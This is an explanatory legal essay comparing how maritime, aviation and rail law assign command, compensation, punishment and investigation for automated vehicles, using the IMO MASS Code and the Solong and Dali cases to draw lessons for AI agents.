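# How maritime, aviation and rail law allocate blame for automated operation, and which of their rules could fit AI agents

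## What the law asks after an automated vehicle has an accident

Maritime, aviation and rail law each combine international treaties with national rules, and rail law is the most national of the three. All three have dealt for decades with automated operation, in which a machine performs control tasks, from an autopilot supervised by a pilot to a train with nobody on board. After an accident, they hold different people responsible, even where the machines and the mistakes are much alike. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Few settled rules exist on who is responsible for the harm such agents do. The three transport industries have long experience of dividing responsibility among the people around a machine, and there is some evidence about which divisions helped them learn from accidents.

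In an invented example, a cargo ship with no crew on board is nearing port while a supervisor in a control room ashore monitors it and two other ships. The steering computer fails and an alarm sounds. The supervisor has twenty seconds before the ship reaches a fishing boat, spends most of them working out which ship the alarm concerns, and acts too late. The collision injures two fishermen.

Lawyers would ask four separate questions about the accident. Who was in command, meaning who held authority over the ship and the duty to keep it safe? Who pays the fishermen? Who can the state punish, by prosecution or by taking away a licence? And who investigates, and for what purpose?

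The supervisor, the only person near the controls, may not have been in command or caused the collision, and may not have to pay or face punishment. Command belongs to the master, the person with overriding authority over the ship's safety. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026. Under the code, every ship it covers should have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation. The supervisor is a "remote operator" under the code and need not be the master. If the supervisor was careless, the shipowner pays, usually through its insurer. Punishment depends on the criminal law of the countries concerned. A prosecutor could charge the supervisor, or could look instead at the manager who gave one person three ships to watch. Safety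 investigators, working separately from the police and the courts, would try to establish why the collision happened in order to prevent another.

Suppose the master was asleep at home, having left a competent deputy in charge. The master still had the responsibility of command, but will probably pay nothing and has probably committed no crime. The shipowner owes money without having touched a control. The supervisor, with twenty seconds and three screens, may have had no real chance to prevent the accident. This is a capability gap, in which a person is responsible for something but lacks the information, time, authority or means to do it. Automation tends to create such gaps because it hands control to a human after the machine has failed.

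Real cases divide in the same way. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Although the pilots were in command, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted the airline and the aircraft's maker, Airbus, of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. Airways reported that the appeal judges pointed to risks the companies already knew of, including ice in the speed sensors and inadequate pilot training. Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Separate rules governed the families' right to compensation, which did not require a criminal conviction.

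### The terms of liability

Under fault-based liability, a person pays only if they failed to take the care the law expects and that failure caused the harm. The fishermen would win if the shipowner had skipped maintenance on the steering computer, but might get nothing if no reasonable owner could have foreseen the breakdown. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has taken the same view of harm by AI. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, losses usually stay with whoever suffered them unless someone was negligent or had promised a result. *AI and the Law* (2025) is a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales. In summarising it, the law firm Wiggin uses the term "liability gaps" for cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system did.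 A speaker quoted in the Law Gazette thought the problem more theoretical than real, since in most actual cases somebody decided to use the system, but conceded that causation could be hard to prove.

Strict liability is a duty to compensate that does not depend on proof of fault. If a flight computer fails and the aircraft drops sharply, an injured passenger can claim from the airline even if nobody made a mistake. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) describes such a system covering passengers, baggage, cargo and people on the ground, and takes the view that it will still work when the aircraft is remotely piloted or autonomous.

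An employer is also liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If the supervisor ashore had fallen asleep, the fishermen could claim from the company that employed the supervisor. But this rule requires a wrong by a person, so it does not make the employer liable when a computer fails and no employee has been careless. A court cannot simply treat the computer as an employee, because English law gives an AI system no legal personality, as Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement* explains. Liability therefore has to rest with people or companies.

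Product liability falls on the maker of a defective product. If the steering computer froze whenever two alarms came at once, its producer could owe the fishermen compensation. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes this liability strict for death, personal injury and some property damage. The act covers AI inside a tangible product, but it is doubtful that it covers software supplied without one, and the speaker in the Law Gazette said it does not cover pure software at all. The Law Commission began a general review of product liability in 2025, and thinks makers and designers may face more lawsuits as aviation becomes more automated.

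Limitation of liability caps what a liable party must pay for one accident. If the fishermen and other claimants prove losses of 30 million euros and the cap for a ship of that size is 10 million, they share the 10 million, unless they can prove conduct bad enough to remove the cap. Channelling directs all claims to one party, whoever caused the harm. After a tanker spill, the owner of a beach hotel claims from the tanker's registered owner, even if a charterer's mistake caused the spill. Aviation has a looser version, which the Law Commission describes as strict rules that channel liability through the carrier, operator or owner, but an injured person in England may also sue the manufacturer under the general law.

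Criminal negligence is carelessness so serious that the state punishes it, though countries draw the line in different places. A manager who knew that the steering computer had failed on four earlier voyages and sent the ship out anyway would risk prosecution almost anywhere. Victims receive none of the fine, and its size may bear no relation to their loss. AFP, for example, described the penalties over Flight 447 as symbolic.

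### Degrees of automated operation

In aviation, "autopilot" covers a range of systems that assist a pilot on board, who keeps final authority over the flight as pilot in command. Aircraft without a pilot on board are either remotely piloted or autonomous, and the legal distinction depends on whether anyone can intervene. Under the British rules, a person who watches an aircraft fly itself and could change its course counts as its remote pilot, and the Law Commission recommended in May 2026 that this should stay so. Some in the industry had proposed a new role of "flight supervisor", who would oversee several aircraft at once and step in only in exceptional cases. The Commission declined to create it, partly because it could not distinguish such a supervisor from a remote pilot. It also recommended that remote pilots on commercial flights have the same responsibilities as the commander of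 a crewed flight. If no one can intervene, the operation is autonomous, and some of the pilot's duties should then pass to the operator, the organisation that runs the flight. The Commission does not expect autonomous operation in the medium term.

If the ship in the invented accident had been a drone, the supervisor would legally have been its pilot. The definition clearly settles who is responsible but not whether twenty seconds were enough, so the Commission wants extra safeguards before regulators let one pilot fly several aircraft at once.

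The law firm Haynes Boone lists the four degrees of autonomy that the IMO first used for ships: a crewed ship with automated decision support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. The MASS Code instead applies to each function separately. Navigation may be autonomous while people on board look after the engines, and the mode may change during a voyage. A ship comes under the code only if its automation adds to or replaces what the crew would otherwise do. The code defines an "agent" as a human or a piece of software that performs or supervises control actions, so software can be assigned a task, but the master must be human and must have the means to intervene. Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, which would be hard to provide with one supervisor, three ships and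 twenty seconds. The code is also relevant to the fourth question, since investigators can request the ship's logs, including the record of automated decisions.

The code is voluntary so far. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a binding version. Ships that sail with no crew are still few.

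Railways have gone furthest with automation. The International Association of Public Transport, UITP, grades train automation from 0, a tram that runs on sight in street traffic, to 4, where trains run with no operating staff on board. In grade 1, the driver is in charge, but automatic train protection brakes the train if the driver goes too fast or too far. In grades 2 and 3, software drives the train and staff do the rest. On several London Underground lines, the software starts and stops the train while an operator decides when it is safe to close the doors. The Docklands Light Railway, also in London, has had no driver since 1987, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020), though a member of staff rides on each train.

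Metros began running unattended trains, known as grade 4 automation, in 1981. According to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), these automated lines covered 2,279 kilometres in 60 urban areas by the end of 2023, which was 11 per cent of the world's metro length and 75 per cent more than in 2020. Shanghai then had the longest automated network, at 174 kilometres. Riyadh's six new lines have since passed it with 176, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025).

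The main example of driverless trains outside cities is in the Pilbara, a mining region in north-western Australia, where Rio Tinto has used them to carry iron ore since 2019. According to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*, staff in Perth, 1,500 kilometres away, set a train's route. Once it is moving, computers on board and in the operations centre drive it and its 2.4 kilometres of wagons across the desert and over 42 public level crossings. Railway Technology reported that, with a later extension, the system has 220 trains on more than 1,866 kilometres of track.

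Other main lines have not followed, mainly because of the track rather than the train. A metro has its line to itself, but an ordinary railway would need either complete fencing, which is too costly, or much better equipment for detecting obstacles, as Orzechowski (2025) explains in *Autonomous inland shipping*. She adds that European Union law on railway interoperability contains no exception for driverless main-line trains. The Pilbara avoids much of the difficulty because it is thinly populated, although motorists there do meet trains with empty cabs at level crossings.

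The word "autonomous" therefore means different things in different industries. An aircraft is autonomous only if nobody can intervene. A ship is autonomous if the system determines its own control actions under specified conditions, even though a master stands ready to override it. Under the aviation definition, a ship in the code's autonomous mode would count as remotely piloted. A railway reaches its highest grade of automation when no staff are on board, even if a control centre watches closely.

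### The usual answers

Exceptions aside, each industry answers the four questions as follows.

| Question | Sea | Air | Rail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in command? | The master, on board or ashore | The pilot in command or remote pilot | No single person: the driver controls the train, and the signalling system gives it permission to move |
| Who pays? | The shipowner, usually up to a limit; for collisions, only on proof of fault | The airline for passengers, the operator or owner for people on the ground, in most cases strictly | The railway company, strictly or for fault depending on the country and the journey |
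| Whom can the state punish? | The master and officers most often, sometimes the company | Pilots or companies, in countries that prosecute; rarely anyone in Britain | Drivers, signallers, managers or companies, under national law |
| Who investigates? | The safety body of the ship's flag state, often together with that of the coastal state | The safety body of the country where the accident happened | The national rail safety body, where there is one |

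Removing the crew complicates the question of who had authority much more for ships than for trains. A train driver never had the authority to proceed on personal judgement alone. A train needs a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated point, and the signalling system issues it whether or not anyone is in the cab. A ship master's authority developed around a person on board who could see the weather and traffic and give orders on the spot. The MASS Code leaves that responsibility with the master, who may now be ashore and dependent on a data link.

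## The ship's master: responsible for the ship at all times

The master in the invented accident was responsible for the ship even while asleep, as is a master asleep on board. Officers on merchant ships take turns on the bridge, so another officer navigates while the master sleeps. Before sleeping, the master must put a competent, rested officer on watch and leave clear orders, and must come when called. Because this responsibility has always covered more than steering, the IMO could extend it to ships that steer themselves.

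### Where the authority comes from

The main treaty on ship safety is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Under regulation 34-1 of its chapter V, the owner, the charterer, the operating company and everyone else must leave the master free to take any decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. For example, a master may refuse a manager's order to sail into a storm to keep a delivery date, and the company breaks the rule if it interferes.

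The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes binding, requires every shipping company to have a safety management system, a set of written procedures for running its ships safely. The system must follow the same principle by giving the master "overriding authority" and the responsibility to make decisions about safety and pollution prevention, and inspectors can check that it does.

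Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, to exercise effective control over the ship and see that a qualified master and officers are in charge of it. The legal scholar da Luz writes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the article does not make the bridge the legal source of command. Article 98 requires flag states to oblige their masters to help people in danger at sea.

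Rule 5 of the international collision regulations requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, by hearing and by all other available means, so that those on board can fully judge the risk of collision. Radar therefore supplements a human lookout but does not replace one. An officer may be the only lookout in daylight, but only when conditions make that clearly safe. Under Rule 2, the owner, master and crew cannot escape the consequences of neglecting the regulations.

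### Owner, harbour pilot and payer

The owner decides what trade the ship is in, pays for its crew and repairs, and can replace the master. But the owner may not overrule the master on safety. This protection is weaker in practice, because a master who refuses an order may worry about getting another contract.

A harbour pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a port or channel. The pilot usually gives the steering orders, but the master remains in command and must step in if those orders are dangerous. The best-known exception is the Panama Canal, where the pilot takes control of the ship's navigation. Both the master and the pilot can be punished for the same accident. A court in Gothenburg convicted both after the *Misje Verde*, a Norwegian-flagged cargo ship, fatally collided with a motorboat, and gave them suspended sentences, according to BlackSeaNews' *Суд Швеції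 виніс вирок капітану судна з РФ та лоцману*, a Ukrainian report of October 2026.

Command is also separate from liability to pay for damage. After the *Solong* collision, the master went to prison, while the damage claims fall to the ship's owner, whose liability is capped.

### The *Solong*

On the morning of 10 March 2025 the *Solong*, a Portuguese-registered container ship, was sailing from Grangemouth in Scotland to Rotterdam with its master, Vladimir Motin, alone on watch. The American tanker *Stena Immaculate* lay at anchor off the Humber estuary in eastern England with more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel on board. Shortly before 9.47 the *Solong* struck the tanker's port side at 16 knots, about 30 kilometres an hour, and the fuel exploded. Mark Pernia, a 38-year-old seaman at the *Solong*'s bow, died. The trial judge, Andrew Baker, set out these facts in *R v Vladimir Motin* (2026).

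Prosecutors showed that the instruments on Motin's ship had displayed the collision course for more than 30 minutes, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *North Sea boat crash captain convicted over 'exceptionally bad' negligence* (2026). Nobody changed course or speed in that time, and experts found no fault in the navigation equipment.

The prosecution also told the jury that the tanker had been visible to the naked eye for 12 minutes, which at that speed means from just over three miles away. That is hard to reconcile with the interim report of the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), the British body that investigates accidents at sea. In that report, announced in *Solong and Stena Immaculate interim report published* (2025) and quoted in gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*, the MAIB put visibility in the area at between a quarter of a mile and two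 miles. At two miles, the tanker would have been visible for seven and a half minutes. The difference matters little to blame, because radar works in fog and the lookout rule required Motin to use it. The MAIB also found that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge.

Motin denied falling asleep or leaving the bridge. In court, Motin claimed to have first noticed the tanker at 10 to 12 miles (Pennink, *Ship captain denies falling asleep before fatal crash near the Humber Estuary*, 2026). That would have been about 40 minutes before the collision. The defence said Motin had tried and failed to take the ship off autopilot shortly before the impact (Reuters, *Captain tried to change course before fatal tanker crash, UK jury told*, 2026). Motin called this a "mistake" and claimed not to have realised that the autopilot was still on (Sky News, *'What do you want from me?'*, 2026).

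If true, this would have been a familiar kind of automation accident, in which a person believes they have taken control while the machine is still steering. Baker, the judge, did not believe it, partly because the controls had one button for autopilot and another below it for manual steering. Baker thought it implausible that an experienced master had pressed the wrong one, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Ruling on Factual Basis for Sentence* (2026). Baker also doubted that a master who had been watching the tanker carefully would have waited until it was a mile away before turning. At 16 knots, a ship covers a mile in less than four minutes, which leaves little time to recover if something goes wrong.

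Motin was convicted of gross negligence manslaughter. For the sentence, Baker had to decide whether Motin had kept no proper lookout and was unaware of the tanker until about the moment of impact, or had seen it and carried on without sounding any alarm. Baker found that Motin had failed to identify the risk of collision at all, which made the offence only slightly less grave than knowingly disregarding the danger. On 5 February 2026 Baker sentenced Motin to six years, reduced from seven for mitigating circumstances that included Motin's previous good record.

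The Crown Prosecution Service showed that Motin had also disabled the ship's watch alarm. SOLAS requires this alarm, which sounds on the bridge if the person on watch shows no sign of activity for a set period of 3 to 12 minutes, and then alerts others on board. Baker found that Motin routinely sailed without it, knowing that this broke the convention, and therefore gave less weight to Motin's good record. But Baker made no finding that the alarm would have prevented the collision. It detects only inactivity, so someone who is awake but occupied with something else can keep it quiet without looking at the radar.

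Motin had the information, the time, the authority and a working control, and used none of them, so the case posed little legal difficulty. Safety investigators see in collisions like this one a broader need to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in its account of the MAIB's annual report for 2024. Punishing Motin may deter other masters from switching off the alarm, but it does little about the underlying weakness, which is that a person alone on a bridge can stop paying attention to instruments that are working perfectly.

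### What the MASS Code keeps and changes

Autonomous ships raised doubts about all these texts because their drafters had assumed a crew on board. *Charting Regulatory Frameworks for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Testing* (Ringbom, Viljanen and colleagues, 2020), a report to the Finnish government, concluded that countries could approve trials under the existing rules but permanent service would need changes to national and international law. The MASS Code, which the IMO adopted as resolution MSC.595(111), is the first global attempt to make such changes.

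The code leaves the master's role almost unchanged. A human remains responsible in every mode of operation, and the company's safety management system must preserve the master's overriding authority. Autonomous ships must still obey the collision regulations. Software may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change one until the master has checked and approved it.

The main change is that the master may sit in a remote operations centre ashore, but only if no one is on board the ship. If even a few engineers are on board, the master should be on board too.

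A voyage may also have several masters, for example when one control centre hands the ship over to another, but only one at a time. Under the IMO text, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation before taking responsibility. A master who serves on board would normally join in port and could walk round the ship first, whereas a handover between control centres could take place in mid-ocean between people in different countries.

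Every place from which someone can control navigation should have an override for taking over from the automatic system. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system, so that a software crash cannot disable both. This rule addresses the kind of failure that Motin described in court. If the ship moves outside the conditions for which it was designed, it should enter a "fallback state", a safe condition planned in advance, such as stopping and holding position.

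Under the code, systems should keep electronic records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation. The MAIB published its first findings on the *Solong* 24 days after the collision, and a full inquiry usually takes much longer, so investigators would have to ask for shore-based records early. For data stored on board, the code separately calls for a way to protect it during an incident and retrieve it afterwards.

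Working from the draft text, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code. It defines a function as autonomous if the system determines its actions without human intervention, yet it also requires human oversight. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because deciding on an action is different from being able to stop it. A system can choose every change of course while the master keeps the power to cancel any of them. Friedman's doubt is stronger when events move quickly, since a master who must always be ready to take over has to follow them almost as closely as someone steering.

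The code also doesn't address who pays for damage. At the session that adopted it, one delegation stressed the importance of liability, including possible strict liability for ships with more autonomy, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The adopted preamble doesn't mention liability.

While countries try out the voluntary code, the IMO plans to start drafting the binding version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for it to take effect in 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that the date was ambitious and might need to be reconsidered, but kept it. In May 2026 the group ran out of time to discuss how to collect the experience that the binding rules are supposed to be based on. The committee gave that task to its December 2026 session, along with a standard reporting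 form and a specification for a shared database. That session has not yet reported.

### The capability gap, premise by premise

Da Luz argues that the code makes clear who is responsible at sea, but the danger is that this person may be unable to do the job. Much writing on autonomous machines discusses a different danger, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can be held responsible for what a machine did.

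1. One human master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, including when software is steering and the master is ashore.
2. To carry out that responsibility, a person needs accurate information, time to use it, authority over the others involved, and a means of intervening.
3. A master ashore gets these from sensors, software, screens, a data link and company procedures, which other people design, run and approve.
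4. Appointing a master does not make any of those things work.
5. A person can therefore be responsible for a ship without having a real chance to act.

The third premise marks the difference from a conventional ship. A master on the bridge also relies on radar and other people's maintenance, but can look out of the window, feel the ship turn and shout to the crew. A master ashore can lose almost all awareness and control of the ship at once because of a slow connection or a badly designed screen. The difference is clearest in rescue, where a remote master has the same duty as any other to help people in the water but may command a ship with no equipment for lifting them out.

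The second premise is the most open to dispute because it depends on what "responsible" means. In criminal law it is largely correct. To convict Motin, prosecutors had to prove a breach of duty, and part of their case was that he had ample opportunity to prevent the collision. A master ashore with twenty seconds to act and a frozen screen would have a strong defence. In command, however, a sleeping master is responsible for the ship despite being unable to intervene at that moment, which is accepted as fair because the master could make arrangements beforehand. The argument therefore requires that the master had a fair chance to prepare as well as to react.

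On this reading, the argument is directed mainly at those who approve ships. The flag state certifies the arrangement, but its control under Article 94 is only a formality if the master cannot use the authority of the office. Da Luz proposes using the trial period to test handovers between control centres, weak connections, competing alarms and attempts to override under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions would be more informative than a count of voyages without accidents. The code already includes most of the necessary conditions, but it is voluntary and leaves much of the judgement about what counts as "ample time" to each flag state.

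### The case for one named person

There are good reasons not to divide responsibility and command among the master, the remote operators, the software supplier and the company, even though they all shape the operation.

Under Regulation 34-1, a single master who thinks the data link is unreliable can keep the ship in port, and the company may not interfere. If five people shared the responsibility, each could assume that another had checked the link, and none would clearly have the authority to cancel the voyage. A master who may have to answer for an accident also has a strong personal reason to insist on better equipment. This argument is weaker when the defect is hidden, because nobody can refuse to sail over a screen flaw that appears only in an emergency.

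Outsiders also need to know whom to deal with. Coastguards have to be able to reach someone who can give orders to the ship, because a rescue cannot wait while several companies work out whose decision it is. Flag states need a person whose qualifications they can check and whose certificate they can withdraw.

Naming one master does not excuse everyone else. Under the IMO code, software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and the company must document who does which task. The *Misje Verde* convictions show that a court can punish a second person without weakening the master's command. The *Solong* collision shows the risk of treating the named person as the only safeguard. Motin had undivided authority, but nobody else was on the bridge to notice that the alarm was off or that a tanker was ahead.

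These arguments support having one commander per ship if that person has the means to command. They do not settle who should pay damages or face prosecution, and a company that gives a master inadequate equipment should not be able to avoid liability by pointing to the master's formal responsibility.

### One master, several ships

Suppose the hypothetical supervisor in the control room, who was watching three ships, is now the master of all three. The code allows only one master per ship at a time, but its chapter on manning doesn't limit how many ships one master can have.

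It does contain some safeguards. Each ship needs its own document stating the minimum crew or shore staff, and a centre that runs several ships needs a joint watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state concerned. Adding a second ship may mean reviewing the original approval. Screens should sort alarms by ship and let staff pass one ship's alarms to a colleague. When an emergency alarm sounds, the master and other designated operators should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over.

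Two ships may need the master at once. A fire might break out in the second ship's engine room while the master is steering the first away from a fishing boat. A colleague can take over the second ship's alarms, but the master remains responsible for that ship. In May 2026, the IMO committee agreed that the code did not need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks "at this stage". Command of the second ship could pass to another master, who would first need time to understand the situation. The ship could also stop and wait, but that may be dangerous in a busy channel.

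Masters have always delegated the watch while they slept, but only one ship could wake them. A master responsible for three ships may be unable to answer a call from one because another needs attention, through no fault of anyone in the control room. The company created this capability gap when it drew up the roster.

Before approving an arrangement in which one master commands several ships, a flag state could test whether the master has too many by comparing how long each ship can safely go without its master with how long a relief master would need to take command. A ship travelling at 16 knots towards an obstacle two nautical miles away will reach it in seven and a half minutes. If the relief needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the master has too many ships, unless the relief has been following the voyage from the start.

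## Who pays, and up to what limit, at sea, in the air and on rails

A master with too many ships to watch may be unable to prevent a collision, but the victims will claim against the shipowner. How much they recover depends mainly on whether they must prove fault and whether the law caps the total. Victims of a collision at sea must prove fault, and the total is capped. The family of a passenger killed on an international flight faces no cap and seldom has to prove fault. On the railways, both rules depend on the country.

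### Fault in collisions at sea

Liability for collisions at sea has rested on fault for centuries. *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels* (Carey, 2023) traces the history back to the medieval sea codes. Under the Rôles d'Oléron (about 1150), if a ship under sail struck one at anchor, the two sides shared the damage equally if the moving ship's crew swore on the Gospels that they had not done it on purpose. The code's stated reason for making the innocent ship pay half was that its owner might otherwise put an old, decayed vessel in the way of a better one.

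In 1815 the English judge Lord Stowell set out four possible outcomes of a collision between ships. If only the other ship was at fault, its owner pays in full. If only the damaged ship was at fault, its owner recovers nothing. If both were at fault, they share the loss. If neither was, for example in a storm, each bears its own. Courts now divide shared losses by degree of fault instead of equally, but the rule for accidents without fault has not changed. The law therefore treats a software error that no reasonable owner could have found much like a storm, so the fishermen in the invented accident would bear their own losses.

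Carey reports five arguments by the maritime lawyer Barış Soyer for making liability for autonomous ships strict. The two strongest concern proof. Complex software makes it slow and expensive to divide the fault among the companies involved. Software that keeps learning after delivery may also behave in ways its designers never intended, and a court would struggle to find anyone whose carelessness caused that. Carey thinks strict liability may be the logical solution for ships that navigate without human control, though it would be difficult to introduce. The records that the MASS Code calls for would help with proof by showing what the software did, but they would not show whether a careful company should have found the error beforehand. Strict liability would not be new to shipowners, who already bear it for pollution and for injuries to passengers.

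### A limit set by the size of the ship

Victims who prove fault then face a cap on what they can recover. The Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC) was adopted in 1976, and a 1996 protocol raised its limits. The current limits took effect on 8 June 2015, when the protocol had 50 member states with 57 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage (IMO, 2015). The limit depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume rather than weight. There are two funds, one for deaths and injuries and one for property damage and other claims. The amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, worth about 1.33 US dollars each in October 2024. The IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* gives the following rates.

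| Gross tonnage | Deaths and injuries | Property and other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 tons | 3.02 million SDR | 1.51 million SDR |
| Each ton from 2,001 to 30,000 | 1,208 SDR | 604 SDR |
| Each ton from 30,001 to 70,000 | 906 SDR | 453 SDR |
| Each ton above 70,000 | 604 SDR | 302 SDR |

For a ship of 10,000 tons, the fund for deaths and injuries is 3.02 million plus 8,000 × 1,208, or 12.68 million SDR. The property fund is 1.51 million plus 8,000 × 604, or 6.34 million SDR. If the claims exceed a fund, each claimant receives the same proportion of their claim. If the fund for deaths and injuries runs out, the unpaid part of those claims may share in the property fund, but property claims cannot draw on the fund for deaths and injuries.

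Tonnage is easy to check, and it lets an insurer calculate the largest likely bill before the ship sails. But tonnage is a poor guide to how much damage a ship can do. The *Solong* hit a tanker full of jet fuel, yet the size of the fund was based on the tonnage of the *Solong*, a small container ship.

Article 1 of the *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims 1976* allows salvors and a ship's owner, charterer, manager and operator to limit their liability. It also protects people for whose acts they are responsible, such as the master, but it does not list shipbuilders or software suppliers. If an automated ship causes a large loss that claimants cannot fully recover from the owner, they will have good reason to sue the company that wrote the navigation software, because it has no maritime limit. A company that runs the control centre ashore could probably limit its liability,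 either as an operator or because the owner is responsible for its work.

### The owners of the *Solong* keep their limit

Under article 4 of the convention, a claimant can break the limit only by proving that the loss resulted from the liable party's personal act or omission, and that this party either intended such loss or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such loss would probably result".

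The owners of the *Solong* asked the Admiralty Court in London to confirm the limit on their liability. The companies that owned and chartered the *Stena Immaculate* opposed them, claiming for the tanker, which they said was damaged beyond economic repair, and for the cargo and crew claims they had already settled. The *Solong*'s owners admitted that Motin, whom a jury had by then convicted of manslaughter, was guilty of a gross failure of duty. They argued that this did not affect their limit, and asked the court to reject the tanker companies' defence without a trial.

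The judge who had sentenced Motin also heard this case, *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG v Samskip Multimodal BV* (Baker, 2026), and found for the owners on 22 May 2026, but rejected their reading of "such loss". The owners had argued that the phrase meant the very loss that occurred, so the tanker companies would have had to prove that the owners knew the *Solong* would probably hit the *Stena Immaculate* in particular, which nobody suggested. The tanker companies argued that it meant loss of that type, so knowing that a collision with some ship was probable would be enough.

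Baker preferred the tanker companies' reading because the narrow reading made arbitrary distinctions. For example, if an owner ordered a skipper to ram boats in a dispute over fishing grounds, then on the narrow reading the owner would lose its liability limit only if it knew in advance which boat the skipper would hit. In 2001 Lord Phillips had favoured the narrow reading in the Court of Appeal without needing to decide the point, and several textbooks had treated his remark as settled law.

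Baker also relied on a resolution that the IMO's member states adopted on 15 December 2021. Some of them worried that courts were applying article 4 inconsistently, particularly in Spain and France after the oil tanker *Prestige* sank. Under the resolution, the limit is "virtually unbreakable". To break it, a claimant must show conduct worse than gross negligence, and bad enough that the shipowner would also lose its insurance cover. The conduct of the master and crew is irrelevant.

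The reason is the word "personal" in article 4. A company can act only through people, and the court counts only those who are its "directing mind and will", usually its most senior managers. Here they were two directors who also ran the Hamburg parent company, which manages 26 ships. The tanker companies argued that the "designated person ashore", whom every shipping company appoints to link its ships with top management, must count too. Baker rejected this because that person reports to the decision-makers and is not automatically one of them. The owner keeps its liability limit even if a master causes damage on purpose. But the company could lose its limit if a director kept employing a master known to navigate dangerously and realised that a collision would probably follow.

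The tanker companies had no evidence that either director knew how Motin ran the ship. They asked the court to infer that someone must have reported it, and hoped that the owners' documents would prove them right. Baker called this "an exercise in speculative imagination" and refused to let the case continue just so the companies could look for evidence. Counsel found only one English case in which a claimant had broken the limit under the 1976 convention, and in that case the owner had arranged for the ship to be sunk.

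Claimants must therefore prove what directors knew, which is difficult because any evidence is in the company's own files. Shore control could make this slightly easier, because a company that runs ships from a control centre will hold continuous records of switched-off alarms and ignored warnings. But under article 4 only a director's knowledge counts, and a warning on an operator's screen does not mean that a director knew.

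### The American test and the *Dali*

The United States never joined the convention. Its Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, passed to encourage investment in American shipping, caps the owner's liability at the value of the ship after the accident plus the freight it was due to earn (Patel, 2025, *The Infamous “Titanic” Law and the Key Bridge Collapse*). The worse the damage to the ship, the less money there is for the victims. After the *Titanic* sank, its owners relied on the act, and claims totalling $16 million were settled for $664,000.

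The owner may use this cap only if it had no "privity or knowledge" of the negligence or defect that caused the accident, meaning it was neither personally involved nor aware. The owner has to prove this, which reverses the convention's burden of proof. Courts have generally required the owner to show that it hired a competent crew and repaired any defects that reasonable diligence would have revealed. An American court would have asked the *Solong*'s owners to prove that reasonable checks would not have revealed that its master routinely sailed with the watch alarm off.

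They might still have succeeded. In a case decided in 2008, the fishing vessel *Gulf Shore* had hit an oil platform while a broken refrigeration system distracted its crew. The owner could have given the crew better procedures for avoiding collisions, but the courts treated the accident as a mistake of navigation and let the owner keep its limit on liability.

The *Dali*, a container ship of about 95,000 tons, lost power in Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the blackout to one loose signal wire. The backup systems meant to restore power automatically did not work as designed.

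The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked the court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million. Maryland first estimated that a new bridge would cost $1.8 billion. In May 2026 the companies agreed to pay the state $2.25 billion, about fifty times the limit they had claimed, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). They also paid the federal government $100 million. The companies probably doubted that they could prove their lack of knowledge in court, since companies do not normally pay so far above a limit they expect to keep.

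The convention would have set a higher limit for the *Dali* but made it much harder to break. For a ship of 95,000 tons, the fund for property claims would have been about 44 million SDR, or $59 million, with a further 88 million SDR for deaths and injuries. Maryland would have had to share the $59 million with everyone else whose property was damaged, unless it could prove recklessness by a director.

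No court has decided whether the 1851 cap applied to the *Dali*. The trial on that question was due to open on 1 June 2026. By then the companies had settled all the claims for the deaths, and only 11 of the original 54 claims remained, according to *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Judge James Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely. The city and county of Baltimore agreed to the delay because they expected a conviction in the federal criminal case against Synergy to prove that the companies could not limit their liability.

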